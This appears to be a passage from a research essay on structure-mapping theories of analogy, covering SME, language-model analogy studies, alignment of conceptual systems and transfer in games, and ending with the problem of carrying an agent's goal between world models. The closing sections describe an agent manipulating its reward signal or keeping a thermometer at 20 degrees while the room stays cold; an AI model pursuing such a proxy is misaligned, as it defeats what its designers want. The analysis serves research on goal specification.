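There are better ways to choose a code than by taste. One could count how often each predicate occurs in a large collection of descriptions and give the common ones short names, so that the code would be based on that collection instead of an arbitrary choice. Grünwald describes an early proposal to use the code with the best worst case over all possible data, and a later approach that avoids separate codes for hypothesis and data. These methods can make the choice of code much less arbitrary for families of statistical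 models. To use them for analogies, one would first have to decide which descriptions and mappings are possible.

### A fixed cost or a repeated one

In a general-purpose programming language, someone can define HOTTER once in terms of GREATER and TEMPERATURE and use the short name for every later comparison, so the two notations differ by a fixed number of bits. In SME, the difference is added again with every match. Under the rule used above, a hundred matched comparisons between separate pairs of objects score 50 in the short notation and 190 in the long one. With enough data, a real difference in complexity can exceed the effect of the choice of programming language, but more data do not correct for SME's choice of predicates.

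This advantage of description length is limited in practice because it holds only for general-purpose languages, in which nobody can compute the shortest description. The simple code with 4-bit predicates and 2-bit objects has no way to define new words, so the short comparison always takes 8 bits and the long one 16. Analogies also tend to involve small descriptions, for which a fixed number of extra bits can determine the choice.

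SME is partly protected from this objection because it ranks mappings between the same two descriptions, so a change of notation that affects all the competing mappings alike need not change their order. Gentner and Forbus also say that the descriptions are meant to capture how a person construes a situation, which can vary between people and contexts. If so, SME should give different answers for different descriptions, and experiments are needed to find out which description is right. This defence does not help an engineer or an artificial agent that needs the correct mapping, because there is no person whose construal would determine the right description.

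### Descriptions from sketches and stories

Falkenhainer and colleagues wanted to reduce the risk that researchers would tailor a description to get the match they want. Their colleague Janice Skorstad was working on a drawing program that would produce both a picture to show participants and a list of statements for SME.

CogSketch now does something similar on a larger scale. It accepts hand-drawn sketches, pictures copied from slides and the output of deep-learning vision systems. It uses the same kinds of statements to describe Raven's matrices, geometric analogies and odd-one-out puzzles. Using one vocabulary for several tasks makes tailoring less likely, because predicates chosen to make one puzzle easy might not help with the others.

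SME has also worked on drawings by people with no stake in its success. In what Gentner and Forbus call sketch worksheets, a teacher draws the solution to a problem and writes advice for particular mistakes. SME compares a student's sketch with the teacher's and uses the differences to choose which advice to give. More than 30 worksheets for introductory geoscience are available online. A larger system named Companion builds descriptions from text. It has used analogy to learn by reading and to interpret questions at an information kiosk at Northwestern University. These uses show that SME can work with descriptions that nobody wrote by hand for it, but they do not measure how often it finds the right match.

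Generating descriptions automatically reduces the risk of tailoring more than it reduces the dependence on notation. CogSketch still applies one vocabulary, and Donvito and Lieto note that the labels for the drawn objects typically come from OpenCyc, an existing catalogue of general concepts. A direct test would give the same drawings or stories to two encoders built by separate teams and check whether SME selects the same mapping for both.

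Language models offer another way to produce descriptions, and they make it easy to vary the level of abstraction. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, built a system named YARN that decides which of several stories is analogous to a base story. It works in three steps:

- A language model splits each story into short phrases, one per event, such as "Johnny had too many projects".
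- The model then restates the events more abstractly. It gives the general meaning ("tasks workload"), the event's value for the character ("struggle") and its place in the plot ("main event"), and it also sums up each stage of the story ("work overload").
- A separate program scores every possible pair of events for similarity and combines the pairs into a one-to-one mapping. YARN chooses the story whose mapping scores highest.

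In tests on two collections of stories, the abstractions consistently improved YARN's results, and YARN did as well as or better than language models that compared the stories directly. Losing a relationship and being overworked at a job have little in common on the surface, but they can match once both are described as a struggle and as the main event.

The improvement is encouraging for structure mapping, but it also confirms that the result depends on how the stories are encoded. Khojasteh and colleagues write that the remaining difficulties include finding the right level of abstraction and handling causes that a story leaves unstated. The right level can depend on the rest of the story. In isolation, "Tomorrow is their second anniversary" might become "anniversary" or "planning", but after a series of hardships "success" fits better. In YARN, the language model chooses the abstraction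 before the mapping begins, much as the person who encoded the stories did for the early versions of SME.

### Language models without a fixed notation

Language models can also compare stories or words directly, without anyone supplying predicates. If a model chose the same match however the two domains were phrased, that would suggest a stable choice is possible without an agreed notation. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 seemed sensitive to deeper relational structure in stories, as people are, but Lewis and Mitchell, among others, criticised the methods and the interpretation in 2024.

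*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined the internal representations of language models. It found that the models represent the relation that links a pair of things, and that their representations of analogous situations line up with each other. But the models often failed to apply the relation to a new pair. When the researchers replaced the first pair in an analogy that a model had got wrong with one from an analogy it had got right, the model's behaviour changed in at most 38.4 per cent of cases. The paper concludes that in the remaining cases the models could represent the relation but still had trouble transferring it.

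Many tests cannot show whether a model prefers connected systems. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5-mini, with people on 846 word analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Such puzzles can show how good a model's answers are, but each involves only one relation, so there is no system of relations to prefer. Stories contain more structure, but often the model only has to pick which of two stories is analogous to a third. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review of such work, mentions a test of 13 large models on materials from Gentner and colleagues. The review argues that this kind of task mainly tests how a model encodes and abstracts the stories, because the model never has to say which parts of them correspond. YARN's results have the same limitation, since its score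 depends only on which story it picks.

Donvito and Lieto conclude that the evidence does not yet settle whether language models prefer systematic matches, but they lean towards thinking that the models have no built-in preference for them. This is partly because of studies by Musker and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did as well as people on a variety of analogies, but gave much more variable answers when the researchers reworded the questions or added distractions. Wording has a role for language models similar to that of the choice of predicates in SME, so the answers still depend on how the problem is written, even without predicates.

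These findings may not hold for current models. Donvito and Lieto covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found no systematic assessment of newer systems such as GPT-5.2. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, which may be less sensitive to wording.

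## Whether better-connected matches are more often right

People prefer matches that form connected systems, but this preference does not show that such matches are usually correct. They might appeal to people because they are easy to remember or make satisfying explanations. Anyone who relies on an analogy needs to know whether the better-connected of two mappings is more likely to be right. A mapping can be right because it pairs the things that belong together or because its candidate inferences are true, and the evidence differs for these two kinds of correctness.

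### Why a false match should break something

The main argument for trusting well-connected matches is that connected relations constrain each other. If someone pairs the wrong objects, some relation that holds in the base should fail to hold between their counterparts in the target. Such mistakes are easier to notice when each object takes part in more relations.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Two maps show the same ten towns, but one map has no place names. Both show every direct road between two towns, and each pair of towns has one with probability 1/2, independently of the other pairs. Suppose somebody matches eight towns correctly and swaps the other two. The mistake breaks no relation only if the swapped towns have roads to exactly the same towns among the other eight, which has probability 1/2⁸ = 1/256. There are 45 possible swaps, so the expected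 number that break no relation is 45/256 ≈ 0.18.

A larger system allows more mistakes, but the chance of missing each one falls faster than the number of possible mistakes grows. With four towns, there are 6 possible swaps, each with a 1/4 chance of going unnoticed, so an average of 1.5 go unnoticed. With twenty towns, there are 190 possible swaps, but the average number that go unnoticed is below 0.001.

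The calculation assumes that both maps are accurate and that the roads form an irregular pattern. If a road joined every pair of towns, swapping towns in the match would still leave every road matched. The result doesn't depend on nesting, since each road is a simple relation between two objects. Mistakes can be detected because each town has many possible roads.

### Matching systems when the answer is known

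In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) tested a similar idea in simulations. They asked how two people can share a concept such as "mushroom" when each knows different things about mushrooms. They represented one person's concepts as random points on a plane, then copied the points and shifted each copy slightly to represent the other person's. Their program, ABSURDIST, had to match each point with its copy using only the distances between points within each system.

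Like ACME, the program has a unit for every possible correspondence and updates all the units together. The support for matching q with x is

Σ S(D(q, r), D(x, y)) · C(r → y) / (N − 1),

where the sum covers all the other points r in one system and y in the other. D is the distance between two points, S is a number that is highest when two distances are equal, C is the current strength of a correspondence and N is the number of points in each system. A match therefore gains support when q's distances to its neighbours resemble x's distances to the counterparts of those neighbours. Strong rival matches weaken it.

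The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which ABSURDIST recovered every correspondence.

| Points in each system | Shifts of 0.3% | Shifts of 0.6% | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 74% | – | 0.8% |
| 15 | 92% | 17% | less than 1 in a trillion |

Larger systems were easier to match when the shifts were small, as in the example of the towns. When the shifts were larger, the program found all fifteen correspondences in a large system less often than all three in a small one, though it still did far better than guessing.

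ABSURDIST usually found either all the correct matches or none. When it found none, often no correspondence had become strong enough to count, so the failure was visible. SME lacks this useful property because it returns its highest-scoring mapping even when the score is low.

Goldstone and Rogosky also gave the program information from outside the two systems. Without it, the program found 31 per cent of the individual correspondences on average, with fifteen points and shifts of 0.6 per cent. Favouring one correct match from the start could add at most 4.6 percentage points if it helped only that match, but the improvement was much larger because the other matches depend on it. In another simulation, the program could also compare the points' positions directly, as someone might compare two objects' size and brightness. Positions alone worked less well than distances within each system,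 but combining the two worked best. Gentner's rules for analogy discard resemblances between objects, so a matcher that followed them would have lost some accuracy here.

These simulations are a favourable case because one system is a slightly distorted copy of the other. They also use only one kind of relation, distance, so they cannot show whether nested relations deserve extra weight. *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extended the program to several kinds of relation, including relations with a direction.

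### Words, pictures and sounds

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) used systems from different sources instead of artificial copies. One came from a huge collection of web text, another from the objects that appear together in about nine million pictures, and another from the sounds that occur together in about two million short audio clips. In each system, an algorithm placed every concept in a space with many dimensions, with concepts that appear in similar contexts close together. The correct mapping matches, for example, the word "dog" with the dog in the pictures.

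Roads and Love scored each mapping by how strongly the similarities between pairs of concepts in one system correlated with the similarities between their counterparts in the other. They sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy and found that more accurate mappings scored higher. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.99 for text and images, and 0.92 both for text and audio and for images and audio. Smaller sets from text and images showed that this correlation depended heavily on the number of concepts.

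| Concepts | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Compared with the simulations, this is better evidence that relations within two systems can reveal which items correspond. But Roads and Love did not search for the highest-scoring mapping, so their results do not show how often it is the correct one. Some wrong mappings scored higher than the correct one, and even a tiny share of all possible mappings can be a large number. With 59 concepts there are 59! ≈ 10⁸⁰ mappings, so if only one in 10¹⁸ beat the correct mapping, about 10⁶² wrong mappings would still score higher.

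Many of those answers could be nearly right. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the score by only 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin. Small differences between the systems can easily hide a drop of 0.16 per cent. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a mapping matches the right groups than that it matches every concept within them correctly.

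Adding another system helped most when there were few concepts. Roads and Love scored the correct mapping from 0, if every wrong mapping beats it, to 1, if none does. Adding audio to text and images raised the score from 0.50 to 0.61 for ten concepts, but only from 0.945 to 0.954 for 59. The choice of concepts also mattered. In the smallest sets, the words children learn earliest scored 0.65, compared with 0.53 for words chosen at random. According to Roads and Love, systems are hard to align when every concept is about equally similar to every other, because no concept then has a distinctive place.

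People had already labelled the objects in many of the pictures, which may have helped the systems align. Roads and Love also aligned text with a system learned directly from the pixels of images. That alignment was still fairly strong, so shared human labels are not the whole explanation.

### Playing a new game with old knowledge

Learning agents provide a more practical test, because a good mapping should help an agent learn a new task faster. Liu and Stone (2006), in *Value-Function-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning Using Structure Mapping*, used a specialised version of SME to map between tasks in Keepaway, a simulated robot soccer game in which a team of keepers tries to keep the ball from a team of takers. As an agent learns, it builds a value function, which estimates the reward to expect from each action in each situation. Liu and Stone wanted to reuse a value function learned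 with three keepers and two takers in a game with four keepers and three takers.

The larger game has more variables, such as the distances between players, and one more teammate to pass to. Each variable and action in it therefore needs a counterpart in the smaller game. Liu and Stone described both games with diagrams that show, for each action, which variables affect which others and in what way. For example, if the keeper holds the ball, the distance to the nearest taker decreases. For each variable under each action, the program computes

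matched links / (base links + target links − matched links),

and it chooses the mapping with the highest total. If a variable has three outgoing links in the base and four in the target, and three of them match, it scores 3/(3 + 4 − 3) = 0.75. The score rewards shared links but gives no bonus for nesting.

For the variables the agent can observe, the program found exactly the mapping the researchers had written by hand. They ran no new learning experiment, because earlier ones with the handwritten mapping had succeeded. *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, which extends those experiments, reports a "dramatic speedup in learning" with all three methods it used to represent value functions.

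The correct mapping scored only 0.36, on a scale where a game matched with itself scores 1. The low score is less surprising given that a one-to-one mapping could cover at most 44 per cent of the larger game's combinations of variables and actions. The program then gave each leftover variable or action the best available counterpart, even if that counterpart was already in use. A correct mapping can therefore have a low score, as long as the rival mappings score even lower.

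Much of the work was manual. Liu and Stone drew the diagrams from their knowledge of soccer and of the takers' strategy. They added hidden variables because the original variables could not express how each action changes the players' positions. They also had to supply the rules for converting one value function into the other once the program had found the mapping. The search took more than a day. The two games are closely related, and Liu and Stone had helped write the mapping used as the standard. The result shows that structure mapping can recover an intended correspondence from a suitable description, but it is weak evidence that this would work with descriptions written by people who did not already know the answer.

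In *Transfer Learning through Analogy in Games*, Hinrichs and Forbus (2011) used SME to apply experience from growing one city to another in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. This raised food production in the first game by 36 per cent, but the benefit was not reliable until the program also transferred its failures, so that it could avoid repeating bad decisions. The advantage shrank in later games because a program without previous experience soon caught up. Their earlier paper on this task, *Analogical Learning in a Turn-Based Strategy Game*, describes a qualitative model of the game that helped the program adapt old decisions and work out why they had succeeded or failed.

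Hinrichs and Forbus then turned to three families of simpler games. In Escape, an explorer crosses obstacles; in Wargame, a soldier shoots opponents in a maze; and in Micro-Rogue, a hero fights monsters to get an amulet. An independent evaluator designed the test games and withheld them until the program was final. The program also renamed every game-specific predicate so that no two games shared any. To measure the benefit of transfer, they plotted the best score so far against the number of attempts, with and without it. The area between the two curves averaged 27 per cent of the area of the box around them over 34 test scenarios.

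They also checked by hand how often SME had matched the right predicates. SME used two methods to match non-identical predicates. One allowed a match if both predicates belonged to the same close category, such as "scroll" and "potion", which are both types of object. The other compared the predicates' roles in the game, so reading a scroll could match drinking a potion because both can affect the hero's health.

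| Games | Correct matches by category | Correct matches by role |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 94% | 72% |
| Micro-Rogue | 72% | 43% |
| Wargame | 82% | 74% |
| Base and target from different families | 24% | 42% |
| All | 75% | 59% |

Structure was thus a useful but fallible guide, and matches by category were least accurate when the games came from different families. There was little transfer between families, but this is not a fair test of the mappings, because the program had mastered only one of the eight base games in that condition and had nothing to transfer from the other seven.

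Adding more structure did not always help. Hinrichs and Forbus had expected the logical rules that define each game to be useful, but left them out because they produced too many irrelevant matches in SME. In some Micro-Rogue games, SME matched armour with a weapon because the game had no separate actions for wearing armour and wielding weapons, so nothing in the structure favoured the correct match. This rarely caused problems during play.

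As in the soccer study, people supplied a good deal of what the program used. The researchers gave it routines for recognising coordinates, quantities and goals, a general vocabulary for describing games, and strategies for experimenting. The independent evaluator supplied the base games for each test, so the program did not have to find a useful one. Neither study compared SME with a similar matcher that ignored connections between relations. Together, the studies show that structural matches can be useful, but not how much of the benefit came from systematicity.

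### Heat as a fluid

Scientists once used fluid flow to understand heat, much as the example of the beaker and the coffee does. The analogy is highly systematic, because the laws have the same form in both domains:

difference in pressure = rate of flow × resistance

difference in temperature = rate of heat flow × resistance.

A central part of the theory of fluid flow is that fluid is conserved. If one vessel gains water, the water must come from somewhere else. The corresponding candidate inference, that heat is conserved, is false. Rubbing your hands together warms both without cooling anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analogy was extremely influential in the theory of heat conduction, but by Hesse's standard it became unacceptable once scientists discovered that heat is not conserved.

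This failure reveals a gap in the argument that a false match will make some relation fail to hold. A relation can expose a mistake only if someone knows whether it holds in both domains. A candidate inference has no counterpart in the target's description yet, so there is nothing for it to contradict. Relations known to hold in both domains can support the correspondences between their objects, but they support a further inference only if domains that agree where someone has checked also tend to agree elsewhere. Heat flowing along a metal bar behaves like a conserved fluid, so no number of such experiments would have revealed the mistake.

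### Swans and the climate of Mars

Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, argues from such cases that greater systematicity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a more plausible inference.

To show that it is not sufficient, he uses an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, it holds in both directions, and if it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

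This example is weaker evidence against systematicity than it seems. The three formal properties do not explain why swans gather in groups, so the inference has little connection with the structure that the domains share. The original SME would also not match the two relations, because they have different names. But the earlier examples of rumours and doubts support Bartha's broader point that higher-order relations are easy to produce, and they do not depend on such a loose connection.

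His argument that systematicity is not necessary is stronger. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so its climate was probably more favourable to life then. But present-day Mars is more like Antarctica, because both are freezing. If plausibility increased with systematicity, the analogy would support life on Mars today more strongly than life on ancient Mars, even though the shared cold makes life less likely.

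The example, like Lee and Holyoak's experiments on preventive causes, counts against using systematicity to judge an inference. It doesn't count against using systematicity to choose the mapping, because the lakes could have the same counterparts on Mars in either period.

Bartha also mentions that archaeologists and anthropologists argue from the appearance of artefacts. If two tools look alike, this can be good evidence that people used them for the same purpose, even without a detailed system of shared relations. The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that only a particular fact about the target can justify an analogical inference. Bartha (2020) agrees with him that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema.

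### Proposing first and testing later

Supporters of structure-mapping theory can accept most of this, since they use other programs to check inferences. On this view, systematicity is a way to find conjectures worth testing. The encyclopedia describes a similar sense of "plausible", in which an idea is plausible if it passes an initial screening and deserves further investigation, whatever its probability.

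The history of heat also fits this view. The physicist N. R. Campbell thought that analogy with familiar laws distinguished Joseph Fourier's theory of heat conduction from the many other theories that could have explained the same facts. Comparing heat to a fluid helped scientists find a good law of conduction, even though heat is not a conserved fluid.

Hinrichs and Forbus's program tests the strategies it transfers. If one fails in the new game, the program discards it and adds a goal to learn what to do instead. Because it stores each strategy as a hierarchy of smaller tasks, it can often replace one faulty part and keep the rest. Suppose that a strategy depends on five translated predicates, each correct with probability 0.75, independently of the others. All five are correct only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24 per cent of the time, but on average 3.75 of them are. The program would therefore usually have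 something to repair, but it would usually have much less to learn than if it started from nothing.

This approach works when failures are easy to recognise and correct. For example, a program that loses a game can detect the loss and play again. The approach is harder to apply when a failed test would do serious damage, or when the mapping itself determines what counts as success, as it does for an agent translating its goal.

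The reply also leaves part of the original question open. Even if systematicity only proposes conjectures, it is worth using only if those conjectures succeed more often than those from other methods, or take less effort to find. The game studies compared transfer with no transfer, or an automatic mapping with a handwritten one, so they do not test this.

### When a shared connection is evidence

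A preserved relation is stronger evidence for a mapping when a wrong mapping would have been more likely to break it. Suppose a correct mapping preserves each relation with probability p and a wrong one with probability q. Each preserved relation multiplies the odds that the mapping is correct by p/q, if the relations are independent. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, ten preserved relations multiply the odds by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Each broken relation divides the odds by 5, because a correct mapping breaks a relation with probability 0.1 and a wrong mapping does so with probability 0.5.

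If wrong mappings preserve a relation as often as correct ones do, the relation is not evidence that a mapping is correct. This explains why Roads and Love got so little evidence from ten concepts, and why armour could match a weapon. Restating a fact also adds no evidence. If PARENT(a, b) matches, CHILD(b, a) will match too, whichever mapping is correct, so the two together multiply the odds by only 1.8.

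Preserved relations are also weaker evidence for a match when one person writes both descriptions with a particular analogy in mind. That person will tend to choose facts and predicates that fit together, so even a wrong mapping is more likely to preserve the relations. The alignment of text with images is more convincing because nobody arranged the web pages to match the pictures.

Depth adds evidence only if a wrong mapping could preserve the lower relations but break the one above them. In the water example, the CAUSE statement has no counterpart in the description of the coffee, so no mapping can preserve or break it. The CAUSE statement is a good reason to investigate whether the temperature difference drives the flow of heat, but it is not evidence that the difference does so.

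There must also be a correct mapping to find. Roads and Love's text and images describe the same world, so the word "dog" has a definite counterpart in the images. Water and heat are different things, and which of their parts correspond depends partly on what someone wants to explain. An agent's old and new world models are more like the text and images, because both models describe the environment the agent acts in.

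## Carrying a goal from one world model to another

An agent can compare the predictions of its old and new world models before it translates its goal. De Blanc's method uses this comparison to choose φ, the function that maps each new state to an old one.

### Simulating each model with the other

In de Blanc's models, the environment is in one of a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, the table T₀ˣ gives the probability of each transition between states in the old model, and T₁ˣ does the same for the new one. The tables A₀ and A₁ give the probability of each sensor reading in each state of the old and new models, respectively. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both models.

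De Blanc requires that φ depend only on structure and that it be an isomorphism if the models are isomorphic. He also asks that φ be nearly an isomorphism if the models are nearly isomorphic. This last case is the one that matters in practice, because an agent has no reason to replace its model with an identical one. He expects the old and new models to be similar because both resemble the same reality.

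To make "nearly" precise, he adds a second function from old states to new ones, called φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly reverse φ. Together, the two functions let each model simulate the other. If φ translates a state of the new model into the old one, the old model predicts the result of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates that result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts by itself. The same should hold in the other direction. Sensor readings mean the same in both models, so they need only one translation. A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

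De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all outcomes. If an outcome is certain under p and has probability 1/2 under q, the divergence is 1 bit. If it has probability 0 under q, the divergence is infinite. Let D be the total divergence over all the states in a table. The method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

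Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The paper's printed formula has an extra translation in each of the two sensor terms. This must be a slip, because it would translate a sensor reading as if it were a state. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.

### The corridor turns out to be longer

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the most plausible goal is now the right-hand end, cell 5. He allows that cell 4 is just about conceivable, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

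His program started from random values and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| New cell | Counts as old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's old goal was to be in old cell 4, so it should now stand in new cell 5. The ends match because of the sensor terms. New cell 5 always produces the reading "right end", and old cell 4 is the only old cell that does. If φ gave new cell 5 zero probability of counting as old cell 4, the divergence would be infinite.

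The movements are harder to reproduce. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 3 to new cell 4. The simulation translates new cell 3 to old cell 2 or 3, moves the agent right to old cell 3 or 4, and translates the result back. The agent ends up in new cell 4 with a probability of only 0.36 and overshoots to new cell 5 with a probability of 0.50. This prediction adds −log₂ 0.36 ≈ 1.5 bits to the total. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this is much less true in the middle of the corridor, where new cell 3 returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time. This inaccuracy does not affect the goal, because every cell except the last is worth 0.

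De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Some readers who discussed it online thought it premature to look for an algorithm while the philosophical questions about changing ontologies remain open. Others asked why he chose Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution counts as the true one. The choice matters because this measure assigns an infinite penalty to some mismatches.

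Another objection is that the agent shouldn't have to search for φ, because the evidence for a new model usually also shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities and for calculating how acceleration changes them. This objection works well for physicists who develop a theory from its predecessor, but less well for an agent that learns its new model from scratch.

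The translated goal can also lose fine detail. Suppose the old model has positions 0 to 9, the agent values each position at its number, and the new model has positions 0 to 99. If φ drops the last digit, every position from 40 to 49 is worth 4, and the value jumps to 5 at position 50. The agent now has no reason to prefer 49 to 40, although its old goal was to get as far along as possible. A probabilistic φ could smooth out the steps by counting position 45 as half 4 and half 5. But de Blanc's criterion depends only on predictions, so any smoothing would be a side effect. One reader proposed that the agent should also prefer utility functions that are smooth, simple and symmetric, but the agent's designer would have to supply these preferences.

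Finally, some new states may have no sensible counterpart in the old model. If minds are independent of bodies in the old model, it has no state for brain damage, yet φ must still map brain damage to some old state.

De Blanc ended by calling for research into "what cognitive algorithms humans use to solve the same problems". Systematicity is an obvious candidate, but no published proposal seems to use structure-mapping theory to translate a utility function between world models. *Structure Transfer* (2025) presents a method for translating statements from one representation to another, including statements that neither original description contains. However, the method applies an existing mapping, and the paper contrasts this with structure-mapping, which discovers one. Liu and Stone used structure mapping to carry a value function from one soccer game to another, but the new game already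 had a defined reward.

### Aligning the two corridors

The corridor is small enough that we can work out by hand what structural alignment would do. The old model contains eight movement facts, such as "moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3", and four sensor facts, one for each cell. The new model has five cells, so a one-to-one mapping leaves one of them without a counterpart.

| Counterparts of old cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Movement facts preserved | Sensor facts preserved | New goal |
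|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (aligned on the left) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | cell 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (aligned on the right) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | cell 5 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 (both ends matched) | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 | cell 5 |

Aligning the corridors at their left ends breaks only two facts. The agent no longer stays where it is when it tries to move right from cell 4, and cell 4 no longer looks like the right-hand end. Aligning them at their right ends breaks the corresponding two facts about cell 1. Matching both ends means skipping a middle cell, which breaks one step to the left and one to the right, whichever middle cell is skipped.

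If every fact counts equally, each of the three mappings preserves ten facts. But the movement facts are relations between cells, and the sensor facts are attributes of single cells, so Gentner's preference for relations rules out the mapping that matches both ends. The other two mappings are still tied. One puts the goal in cell 4 and the other puts it in cell 5, which are the two answers de Blanc considered. Systematicity can't break the tie, because no higher-order relation connects the movement facts.

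De Blanc's method rules out the left-aligned mapping because new cell 4 always produces the reading "neither end" and old cell 4 never does, which makes the divergence infinite. In structural alignment, this mismatch counts as only one broken fact out of twelve.

The left-aligned mapping also leaves new cell 5 without a value. Its best available counterpart is old cell 4, because both look like the right-hand end and in both the agent stays put when it tries to move right. If the agent gives new cell 5 the value of old cell 4, it will be equally satisfied in new cells 4 and 5, and if it comes from the left it will stop one step short of the end.

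Giving extra weight to facts about the goal's cell, old cell 4, breaks the tie. Three movement facts mention this cell: moving right from cell 3 leads to it, moving left from it leads to cell 3, and moving right from it leads nowhere. The right-aligned mapping preserves all three, and the left-aligned mapping preserves two. If these facts count double, the right-aligned mapping scores 10 and the other two mappings score 9 each.

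This weighting uses the agent's purpose to choose a mapping, as Holyoak and Thagard recommend, without assuming that the agent already knows what its goal means in the new model. The extra weight applies to facts about the goal in the old model, and each candidate in the new model can be checked against those facts. The policy is sensible because a mistake about the goal's cell can make the agent fail completely, while a mistake about a worthless cell in the middle does no harm. It would help less if the agent valued many states by different amounts, since almost every fact would then be about something it values.

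### Four identical rooms

Extra weight can break a tie only if the candidates differ in some way. Suppose both models describe a ring of four rooms that look the same, and the models differ only in the rooms' names. The agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and its goal in the old model is to stand in room 1. There are four ways to rotate one ring onto the other, and each preserves all the movement and sensor facts but puts the goal in a different room. Facts about room 1 have the same form as facts about every other room, so giving them extra weight changes nothing. No criterion that ignores the names can identify the right room, whether it uses systematicity, description length or accurate prediction.

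De Blanc's first two requirements also conflict in the ring. If φ depends only on structure, it has to treat all four new rooms alike and all four old rooms alike, because nothing in either model's structure distinguishes its rooms. The only such φ counts each new room as each old room with probability 1/4. This φ is not an isomorphism, although the models are isomorphic. It also makes every room worth 1/4 to the agent, which leaves the agent with nothing to pursue.

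The four isomorphisms score better under his formula than the even mixture. Each has a total divergence of 0, while the mixture has a total of 32 bits, 2 for each of 16 movement predictions. Because the four are tied, a program that searches from random starting values could end up with any of them, and the agent's goal would depend on chance.

One fact from outside the ring's structure is enough to solve the problem. If the agent was in room 1 when it changed models and has not moved since, its current room in the new model corresponds to room 1 in the old one. A scratch on one wall would also work if both models included it. An agent comparing two models of its own surroundings often has a shared position to start from, unlike someone comparing water with heat.

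### Temperature or thermometer

Two candidates can also tie on past predictions without being symmetrical. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room's temperature at 20 degrees. Its new model contains two quantities that might correspond to "temperature" in the old one: the average energy of the air molecules and the number on a thermometer. The thermometer has always worked, so both quantities fit the past data equally well. They would differ if the agent warmed the thermometer with a cup of tea and left the room cold. De Blanc is wary of goals defined by an agent's own sensor inputs for a similar reason. A reward signal only stands in for the changes the designers want in the world, and the agent may manipulate the signal instead of making those changes.

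Causal links can break this tie. Suppose that in the old model, the heater raises the temperature, and the temperature makes people comfortable. In the new model, the heater speeds up the molecules, and their energy both makes people comfortable and moves the thermometer. Mapping temperature to molecular energy preserves both links, while mapping it to the thermometer reading preserves neither, if only direct links count. Structure is useful here because the causal links show what would happen if molecular energy and the thermometer reading stopped matching, which the past data do not show.

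However, a few more links can reverse the choice. Suppose that in the old model the temperature also sets off an alarm, fills in a log and determines a monthly report, and that in the new model the thermometer reading does all three. Matching temperature to molecular energy still preserves two links, but matching it to the reading now preserves three. Under the scoring rule that gave the causal chain 2.9, molecular energy scores 1.0 and the reading 1.5. An agent that followed these scores would keep the display at 20 degrees, however cold the room became. Each new device connected to the thermometer would raise the score of the wrong goal, even though the devices have nothing to do with why anyone wanted a warm room.

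Counting indirect links makes molecular energy the best match, which is the right answer here. Molecular energy indirectly causes the alarm, the log and the report, so it preserves all five links. The reading preserves only four, because the heater affects it indirectly but it doesn't affect comfort. But if the new model includes the temperature of the heater's coil, which lies between the heater's switch and the air, that temperature also preserves all five links, and the agent might try to keep the coil at 20 degrees. Instead of counting indirect links, the designer could give extra weight to the link with comfort, since comfort is the reason for the goal, but then the match would be chosen using the designer's knowledge rather than systematicity.

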